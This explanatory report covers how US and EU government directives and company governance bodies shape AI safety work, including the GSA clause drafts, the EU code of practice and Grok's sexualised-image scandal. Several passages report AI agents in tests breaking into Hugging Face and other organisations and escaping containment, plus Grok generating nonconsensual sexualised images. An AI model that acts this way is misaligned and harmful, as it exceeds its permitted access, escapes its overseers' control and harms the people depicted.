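# How AI companies respond to government directives that affect safety work, and the role of safety staff

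## What counts as a government directive, and where safety staff sit in a company

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their safety staff test the models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards (refusal training, filters, limits on who gets access), write company safety rules and research how to get models to pursue the aims their makers intend, which is called alignment. Governments also want a say in this work. They pass laws on AI, restrict its export, buy a great deal of it and ask companies for commitments.

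In this report, a government directive is any government instruction to an AI company that affects safety work, whether or not a court would enforce it. The definition extends beyond binding law to contract terms and requests because officials have used both to press AI companies on what their models may do.

### The instruments, by legal force

Legislatures pass statutes, usually with months or years of warning. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. A regulator or attorney general then enforces the law and can set much shorter deadlines for a particular company. The company can challenge the statute or the order in court, but it ordinarily has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the measure. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to comply with California's act and the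 European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework commits OpenAI to assess its models for severe harm, including any material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and to publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

An export-control letter works much faster. The US Commerce Department can write to a single company and tell it that it needs a licence to supply a particular product to particular foreigners, and the requirement takes effect when the letter arrives. In August 2022, the chip maker Nvidia learned that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The department doesn't have to publish a draft or take comments first. Companies also have little recourse in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual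 judicial review of agency action. A company can apply for the licence, lobby the department, or argue that officials have breached the constitution or exceeded their powers. In 2026 the government applied export controls to two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Procurement conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the government. The president can set them for all agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, works out the details, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's common purchasing, writes contract clauses. A company generally has until its next contract or renewal to comply. It can comment on a draft clause, protest the terms of a tender before the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims, or choose not to sell to the government.

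Sometimes officials make a contract demand backed by a threat instead of writing a rule. A department that buys from a company tells it to accept new terms by a deadline, which may be only days away, and states the consequence of refusing. The company may lose the contract or face something broader, such as the supply-chain-risk designation at issue in Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms. The company is free to refuse and can challenge the penalty in court, but by then its other customers may already have reacted.

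Any official can ask a company for a voluntary commitment. These commitments carry no legal deadline, and a company has nothing to challenge because it can decline. It can also agree and then interpret the promise narrowly, since nobody can compel a different interpretation. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, OpenAI committed to publish safety evaluations of its frontier (most capable) models. In April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

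A directive's legal force doesn't reliably show how much pressure it puts on a company, though. A company may have a year to prepare for a statute but only a weekend to answer a contract demand, which leaves safety staff less time to work out what the demanded change would do.

### A worked example: the "woke AI" order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under this second principle, developers also must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's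 outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. New contracts must include these terms. A vendor that breaches them gets a reasonable period to fix the breach, and if the agency then terminates the contract, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system.

The order was less strict than its title suggests. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", and he let vendors meet the disclosure part of the neutrality principle by sharing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). He also told OMB to make exceptions for national security systems as appropriate. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a vendor is left with the ordinary remedies of contract law.

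OMB had 120 days to write guidance and took about three weeks longer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued by OMB's director, Vought (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for complaints about biased outputs, and the summary "cards" that describe a model's training, risks and test scores. They can also ask what the safety filters block, how the vendor tests for bias, and whether the vendor altered the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. It expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

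Most of this is paperwork, and safety staff already produce much of it. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance as too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable".

Eight months after an order about political bias, the government's demands expanded to safeguards when GSA turned policy into a draft contract clause. GSA published the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that the agency had bypassed ordinary rulemaking by using the short comment process for updating its standing contracts. The clause was to go into every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities, and would have required contractors to license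 their systems for "any lawful" purpose. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) explained that, under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", subject to a caveat about how officials should construe the duty. Discretionary policies include usage policies and most of the refusals that safety staff train into a model, since few laws require those refusals.

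GSA softened its proposed clause in June after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) called "substantial pushback from industry". The revised clause limits the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and to the features the vendor sells commercially, which would seem to leave a product's ordinary refusals in place. GSA kept the duty to follow the unbiased-AI principles but dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It also added trade secret protection and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* noted that the government may still run unannounced tests for bias with its own benchmarks, and need reveal them only if it takes action against the vendor. The revision was still a proposal,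 open for comment until early August 2026. Most of the changes concern liability, intellectual property and supply chains, so the episode is better evidence of what vendors' lawyers can win than of what safety staff can.

### Four ways a directive changes safety work

The GSA drafts touch on all four of the effects worth looking for in any directive.

A directive can divert staff time and computing power from other work. Staff who are answering an agency's questions about bias testing can't test for other problems during that time, and safeguards need computing power to run. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that a new system for monitoring its models' activity added 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI chose to add that monitoring itself after its agents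 attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but the estimate suggests how much computing power a similar government order might require.

A government directive can make safeguards stricter or looser. The March draft pushed towards fewer refusals, while a regulator worried about weapons or abuse imagery pushes towards more.

A government directive can change who may do the work. GSA first proposed to ban foreign AI systems from its contracts, then replaced that with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US companies develop and run. Export controls go further because they can cover foreign nationals inside the country, including a company's own researchers.

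A directive can also change what a company may publish or share. OMB's guidance requires companies to disclose information to the buyer, while other directives require secrecy. A secret classification or a confidential test can keep safety findings from outside researchers who would check them.

In each case, it is hard to tell whether the directive caused the company to change. The company may have planned the change already, and both sides have reasons to misstate the cause. Officials like to claim results, and companies like to present compliance as principle. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* documents its "current technical and organizational processes", which suggests that the laws behind it changed what OpenAI writes down more than what it does. A directive is more likely to be the cause if the company did something it had earlier declined to do, or stopped something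 it had said it would continue.

### Who decides inside the companies

Most companies have a committee with "safety" in its name. Its power depends on whether it can veto a decision or only give advice, which the decision-maker can set aside.

OpenAI set up a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, as a "cross-functional advisory body" in the December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks. Under the current *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, assesses the remaining risk, and tells leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

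MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that OpenAI's board of directors could veto leadership's decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee now "provides oversight" of those decisions, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that this oversight included the authority to delay a release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee that month, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also exercise oversight for European purposes. The Safety Advisory Group and the heads of safety and preparedness may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but so may the general counsel and other executives, and the legal department runs the process.

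The people in these posts change often, and outsiders cannot always tell who they are. OpenAI did not name the advisory group's members in its April 2025 framework, though a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, chaired the group. In July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company placed the safety department under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that combining research and safety would give safety engineers a say when the company designs a model rather than when it launches one. That is a real advantage, but the drawback is that one executive now answers for both research progress and safety. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team that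 month; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

OpenAI's staff have something close to the power to stop work in one situation. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, Help Net Security reported. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said that staff could not continue training runs that fell short of the new security standards until the runs met them, and she set no time limit. By November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, though review by the Safety Advisory Group remained possible rather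 than required.

Anthropic gives more formal power to people outside its management. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026, the trust can also request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, according to the change log for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework (Anthropic, 2023). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one situation in which the trust has a veto. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the trust must approve.

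Below that level, the chief executive matters most. An early-2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named person in charge of looking after the policy. That officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The company also states that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but that power belongs to management, not staff.

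Google DeepMind is a unit of Google. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, review and approve the response when a model nears a dangerous capability. The councils therefore have more power than advisers would, but they are part of the company and rank below Google's executives.

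Companies built these structures to judge what a model can do, which leaves a gap when a government directive concerns how a model is used. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. A government customer's use of a model for lawful surveillance doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. A demand from a defence ministry can therefore reach the chief executive and the lawyers without passing through a safety committee.

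### How staff can influence the outcome

Without a veto, safety staff have to persuade or embarrass someone who has one. Most of this happens in internal reviews, memos and meetings, and leaves little public trace. Formal channels help a little. In February 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting breaches of its scaling rules. The updated policy has more reporting channels, a way for employees to ask informally whether something is a breach, and protection against retaliation. Such channels cover breaches of the company's own policy, so they are less useful to someone who thinks the policy permits a bad contract.

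Petitions and open letters show how many employees support an argument. Citing the researcher Haydn Belfield, Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that they are effective because AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily find other jobs. Her main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google employees pressed their company to abandon in 2018. Her position paper argues for worker action, but she concedes that resistance to military work seems to have weakened since then. Google could also lawfully give up the Maven contract, whereas an export-control letter leaves management very few choices for staff to influence.

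Once someone has sued, employees can sign an amicus brief, a document that gives the court the views of people who are not parties to the case. The brief can support their own employer or a competitor, and it is written for a judge who may know little about how safeguards work.

Staff can also take concerns outside the company, to regulators, legislators, journalists and independent evaluators. Confidentiality agreements limit this, and whistleblower law protects only some disclosures. That law bears on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its safeguards and monitoring on site. The protocols for this work cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. An employee whose manager has overruled a concern may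 then be able to raise it with an outside assessor on site. However, OpenAI wrote the protocols and chose which organisations to admit.

The last route is resignation, which gives staff freedom to speak but ends their say in the company's decisions. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling smarter-than-human AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, left that October and cited limits on what he could publish. Obsolete reported that OpenAI dissolved both men's teams.

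## The EU code of practice, drafted with the companies it covers

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with a European code that it and its competitors had helped to shape. The code adds detail to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. All of these providers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with cyber attacks or a model acting outside human control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a model belongs to this advanced group if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it.

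The Act leaves open which tests are good enough, who should run them and how a company should organise the work. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explained. Signing a code is voluntary. A provider that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while one that doesn't must still comply and show it some other way. The European Commission (2024) told prospective participants that a formal European standard would eventually offer more than a code, because companies that followed it would be legally presumed to comply with the Act.

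### Drafting the code

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and opened the drafting on 30 September with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, industry bodies, civil society, universities and groups representing copyright holders. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office split the participants into four working groups and appointed independent experts to chair them. The chairs wrote a draft, participants commented at a meeting or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs revised the text. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission reported that participants at the November meetings could question the chairs and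 answer the chairs' questions through online polls.

The chairs also met model providers in separate workshops, first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and again in each later round. By the end, the process had more than 1,400 participants, and thirteen experts had reviewed more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

The Commission's accounts describe participants by type of organisation, so it isn't clear from them whether a company sent safety researchers, lawyers or lobbyists. This matters because a researcher who tests for dangerous capabilities can tell the chairs which tests are feasible, while a policy team has more reason to argue for fewer obligations. Most of the company interventions that became public argued for fewer obligations.

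The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had had little time between the two and had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding detail. Opposition then grew. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, opposed the same draft. It warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and said that members of civil society led the working groups. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

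The third draft, of 11 March 2025, narrowed the safety chapter. The first two drafts had listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that every provider of an advanced model had to assess. The third draft made assessing it optional. Four risks remained compulsory: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The final code kept these four and cut the number of safety commitments from sixteen to ten, partly by merging them. These changes brought the chapter closer to what company safety teams already did, since most tested for weapons and cyber risks and few treated discrimination as a catastrophic risk.

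### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, argued in April 2025 that large technology companies had pressed the Commission into weakening the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Two months later, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made the more specific charge that the Commission had given a small number of leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group Lobbycontrol also took a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

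The official justification for the workshops was that model providers are the "main addressees" of the code. When the European Commission launched the process, it promised to keep the discussions transparent, for example by giving all participants the minutes. Other participants had some access too. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, wrote in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that it had contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts. But Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that even people who praised the process as inclusive said some participants couldn't follow it because the drafting moved quickly and required technical knowledge.

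Keeping minutes of the providers' meetings with the chairs addresses the worry about secrecy better than the worry about influence. A provider could comment in the working groups like everyone else and then talk to the chairs again without its critics present. If this extra access gave providers influence, one would expect the list of risks to narrow, as it did, although the chairs may have had their own reasons for concentrating on catastrophic harm.

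The companies didn't get everything they wanted. The code still expects providers of advanced models to bring in outside evaluators. In July 2025, more than 45 companies, including the French model developer Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years, and a spokesperson replied: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) also reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already called the code unworkable.

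### Who signed, and who refused

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A day later, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google and OpenAI later signed. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

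Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must therefore prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and Meta must do the same for all its duties under the Act. The Commission said companies outside the code would face stricter checks, according to *AI Act*, an analysis by the French law firm UGGC Avocats.

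Despite its refusal, Meta takes part in some shared work on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that build advanced models can be members, which excludes governments and civil society groups. The forum set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research and has published technical reports on how to test models and write safety frameworks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

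Safety researchers at competing companies can use the forum to compare methods without a regulator present, which may let them speak more frankly. The forum can't fine a member, require it to run a test, or stop it from releasing a model. It also can't settle what the AI Act means. It may still have indirect influence in Europe, because the code's safety chapter describes "state-of-the-art practices" and the forum's members largely determine what those practices are.

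### What the signatories changed

OpenAI's frameworks from before and after the code offer the clearest comparison. In April 2025, three months before the code appeared, the company updated its Preparedness Framework to track biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The update dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 covers harmful manipulation, and its four risk areas match those in the code.

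OpenAI removed manipulation from its catastrophic-risk rules but later included a version of it in a document for regulators, which is fairly good evidence that the code made a difference. It is weaker evidence about safety staff's daily work, because OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework and presents the newer document as a record of its current processes. A few days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company had set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code.

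Commitment 8 of the code deals directly with the position of safety staff. It requires a signatory to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, which means checking that the rest of the system works. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, because the clause on allocating responsibilities needed the most clarification. An overworked safety team could use Commitment 8 to ask for more computing power, but the commitment doesn't give the team a veto over a release.

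The AI Office continues to work out what the code requires in a Signatory Taskforce with the companies that signed it. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office explained that a provider's analysis of how people actually use a model can form part of its risk assessment after release. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office also said companies could rely on marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence and procedures. Anthropic's own policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the use of this argument, but under the office's reading, their approval might not be enough in Europe. Many of the companies that helped draft the code therefore also discuss how to apply it, though the AI Office now chairs the meetings.

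### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for another year. Without that power, the AI Office depended on providers' goodwill and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

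Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says dialogue is still its "first tool of choice" and the new powers are for cases where dialogue fails.

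Such cases soon arose. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations in its own tests. Officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.

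Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty had received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the companies asked about safety also received guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that some were Chinese.

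Accounts differ on whether companies had to answer these requests. The German news agency dpa reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that they did. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office dated the first requests 24 August and titled them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a company can ignore a simple request about certain AI systems that the office supervises, but the office can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91 of the Act, which covers models rather than those systems, lets the Commission require documents and other information from providers, so dpa's description is probably closer to the legal position. Virkkunen said that the companies had replied.

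The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to the Portuguese news site ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know themselves what their agents were doing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices since the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

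These questions rely on the companies to describe their own failures. In a November open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to use all its powers, up to removing a model from the market. The Commission had already said in September that it was building secure environments to test models itself, the German trade site etailment reported in *EU-Kommission* (2026).

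Safety staff could fill some of the gap. In August, the AI Office opened a channel through which employees and contractors of model providers can report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The general public has no such route, because it can't use the office's ordinary complaints tool to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explained. An anonymous report may still identify its author if only a few people knew the facts.

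The Commission may also have trouble showing that the Act covers the summer's incidents. Some lawyers say that it applies only to models already on the market, and the models that attacked other organisations were still being tested. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a containment failure can bring a company's internal test under the Act, which gives safety staff a legal argument for stronger isolation. It also means that the regulator has no authority until the harm has started.

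In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The same people said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

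## Orders to stop Grok making sexualised images of real people

In December 2025, Grok began editing photographs of people to undress them. The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so it relied on an older law about online platforms, as Britain did. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it through its own app and website, or by tagging its account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies publicly. xAI had signed only the safety chapter of the EU code. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since acquired xAI and renamed it, first SpaceXAI and then SpaceX Super Intelligence.

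### What Grok produced, and how researchers counted it

Just before Christmas, Grok gained a button that let users edit any image on X, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, but Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December. A user could type a short request, and Grok would edit a stranger's picture to show them in a bikini or a sexual pose and publish the result. The surge in requests started on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

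The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, separately estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. The Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. CCDH covered the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. It sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made and classified them with the help of AI. It judged 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH scaled this up to about 3 million images across X and estimated that some 23,000 of them showed children.

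CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a sexual position, bodily fluids, or revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. This definition includes many legal images, such as an adult's edit of their own photograph, so 3 million is not a count of unlawful images. The estimate for children is more alarming but statistically weaker, because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction, and the AI may also have misjudged ages. The two counts agree well on images of women, for which CCDH's figure was almost 2 million. Both counts exclude anything people made privately in the Grok app.

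X was slow to remove sexualised images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of those in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that others remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

### The legal powers governments used

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act, and they temporarily banned Grok. Other governments began by demanding explanations.

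In Britain, the online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X met the deadline. On 12 January, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, to reassess it before making significant changes, and to take steps to keep users from seeing child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom can order changes and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it.

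The Act covers services where users share material with each other, so it applied to Grok's account on X. It generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic. On 3 February, Ofcom said it therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI the same day. It is looking at whether they processed personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards against harmful images.

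The European Commission first ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January, the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. It is investigating whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether X sent it a report on those risks before launch, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

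California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Bonta told xAI to stop creating sexually explicit images of children, or of adults who hadn't consented, and to respond within five days, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. He cited state laws on public decency and a law on deepfake pornography that had taken effect two weeks earlier, CalMatters (2026) reported. He would have to go to court to impose a penalty.

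A group of state attorneys general also wrote to xAI. They asked how it would make Grok incapable of producing sexualised images of real people, remove the existing ones, act against users who had made illegal content, and let X users control whether Grok could edit their posts, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

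Musk responded to the British case by accusing the government of looking for "any excuse for censorship". He had some support in Washington. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* reported that Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, said Britain was contemplating a "Russia-style X ban".

### What xAI changed, and whether it worked

X first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The media tab on Grok also disappeared, as Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* noted, but this did not stop new requests.

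On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited the feature to paying subscribers. CCDH's count ends on 8 January, so it doesn't measure how much this reduced the number of images. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, later alleged that the limit raised revenue from purchases in X's mobile app by 18% in a single day. He also said that Grok's own app and website stayed free and could produce more graphic material, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

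On 14 January, X added technical blocks on edits that undress people. Bonta acknowledged in his letter that xAI had also blocked Grok in places where making images of people in bikinis is illegal. Around the same time, after discussions with Ofcom, xAI stopped people from using the standalone Grok service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom had no power to investigate the standalone service, so it could not have compelled xAI to make this change.

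The blocks on X came two days after Ofcom opened its case and two days before Bonta's letter, so the letter can't have caused them. The threat of enforcement probably contributed, since X had at first treated the problem as misconduct by users. But the public outcry and the bans in Asia came in the same few weeks, and their effects can't be separated from Ofcom's.

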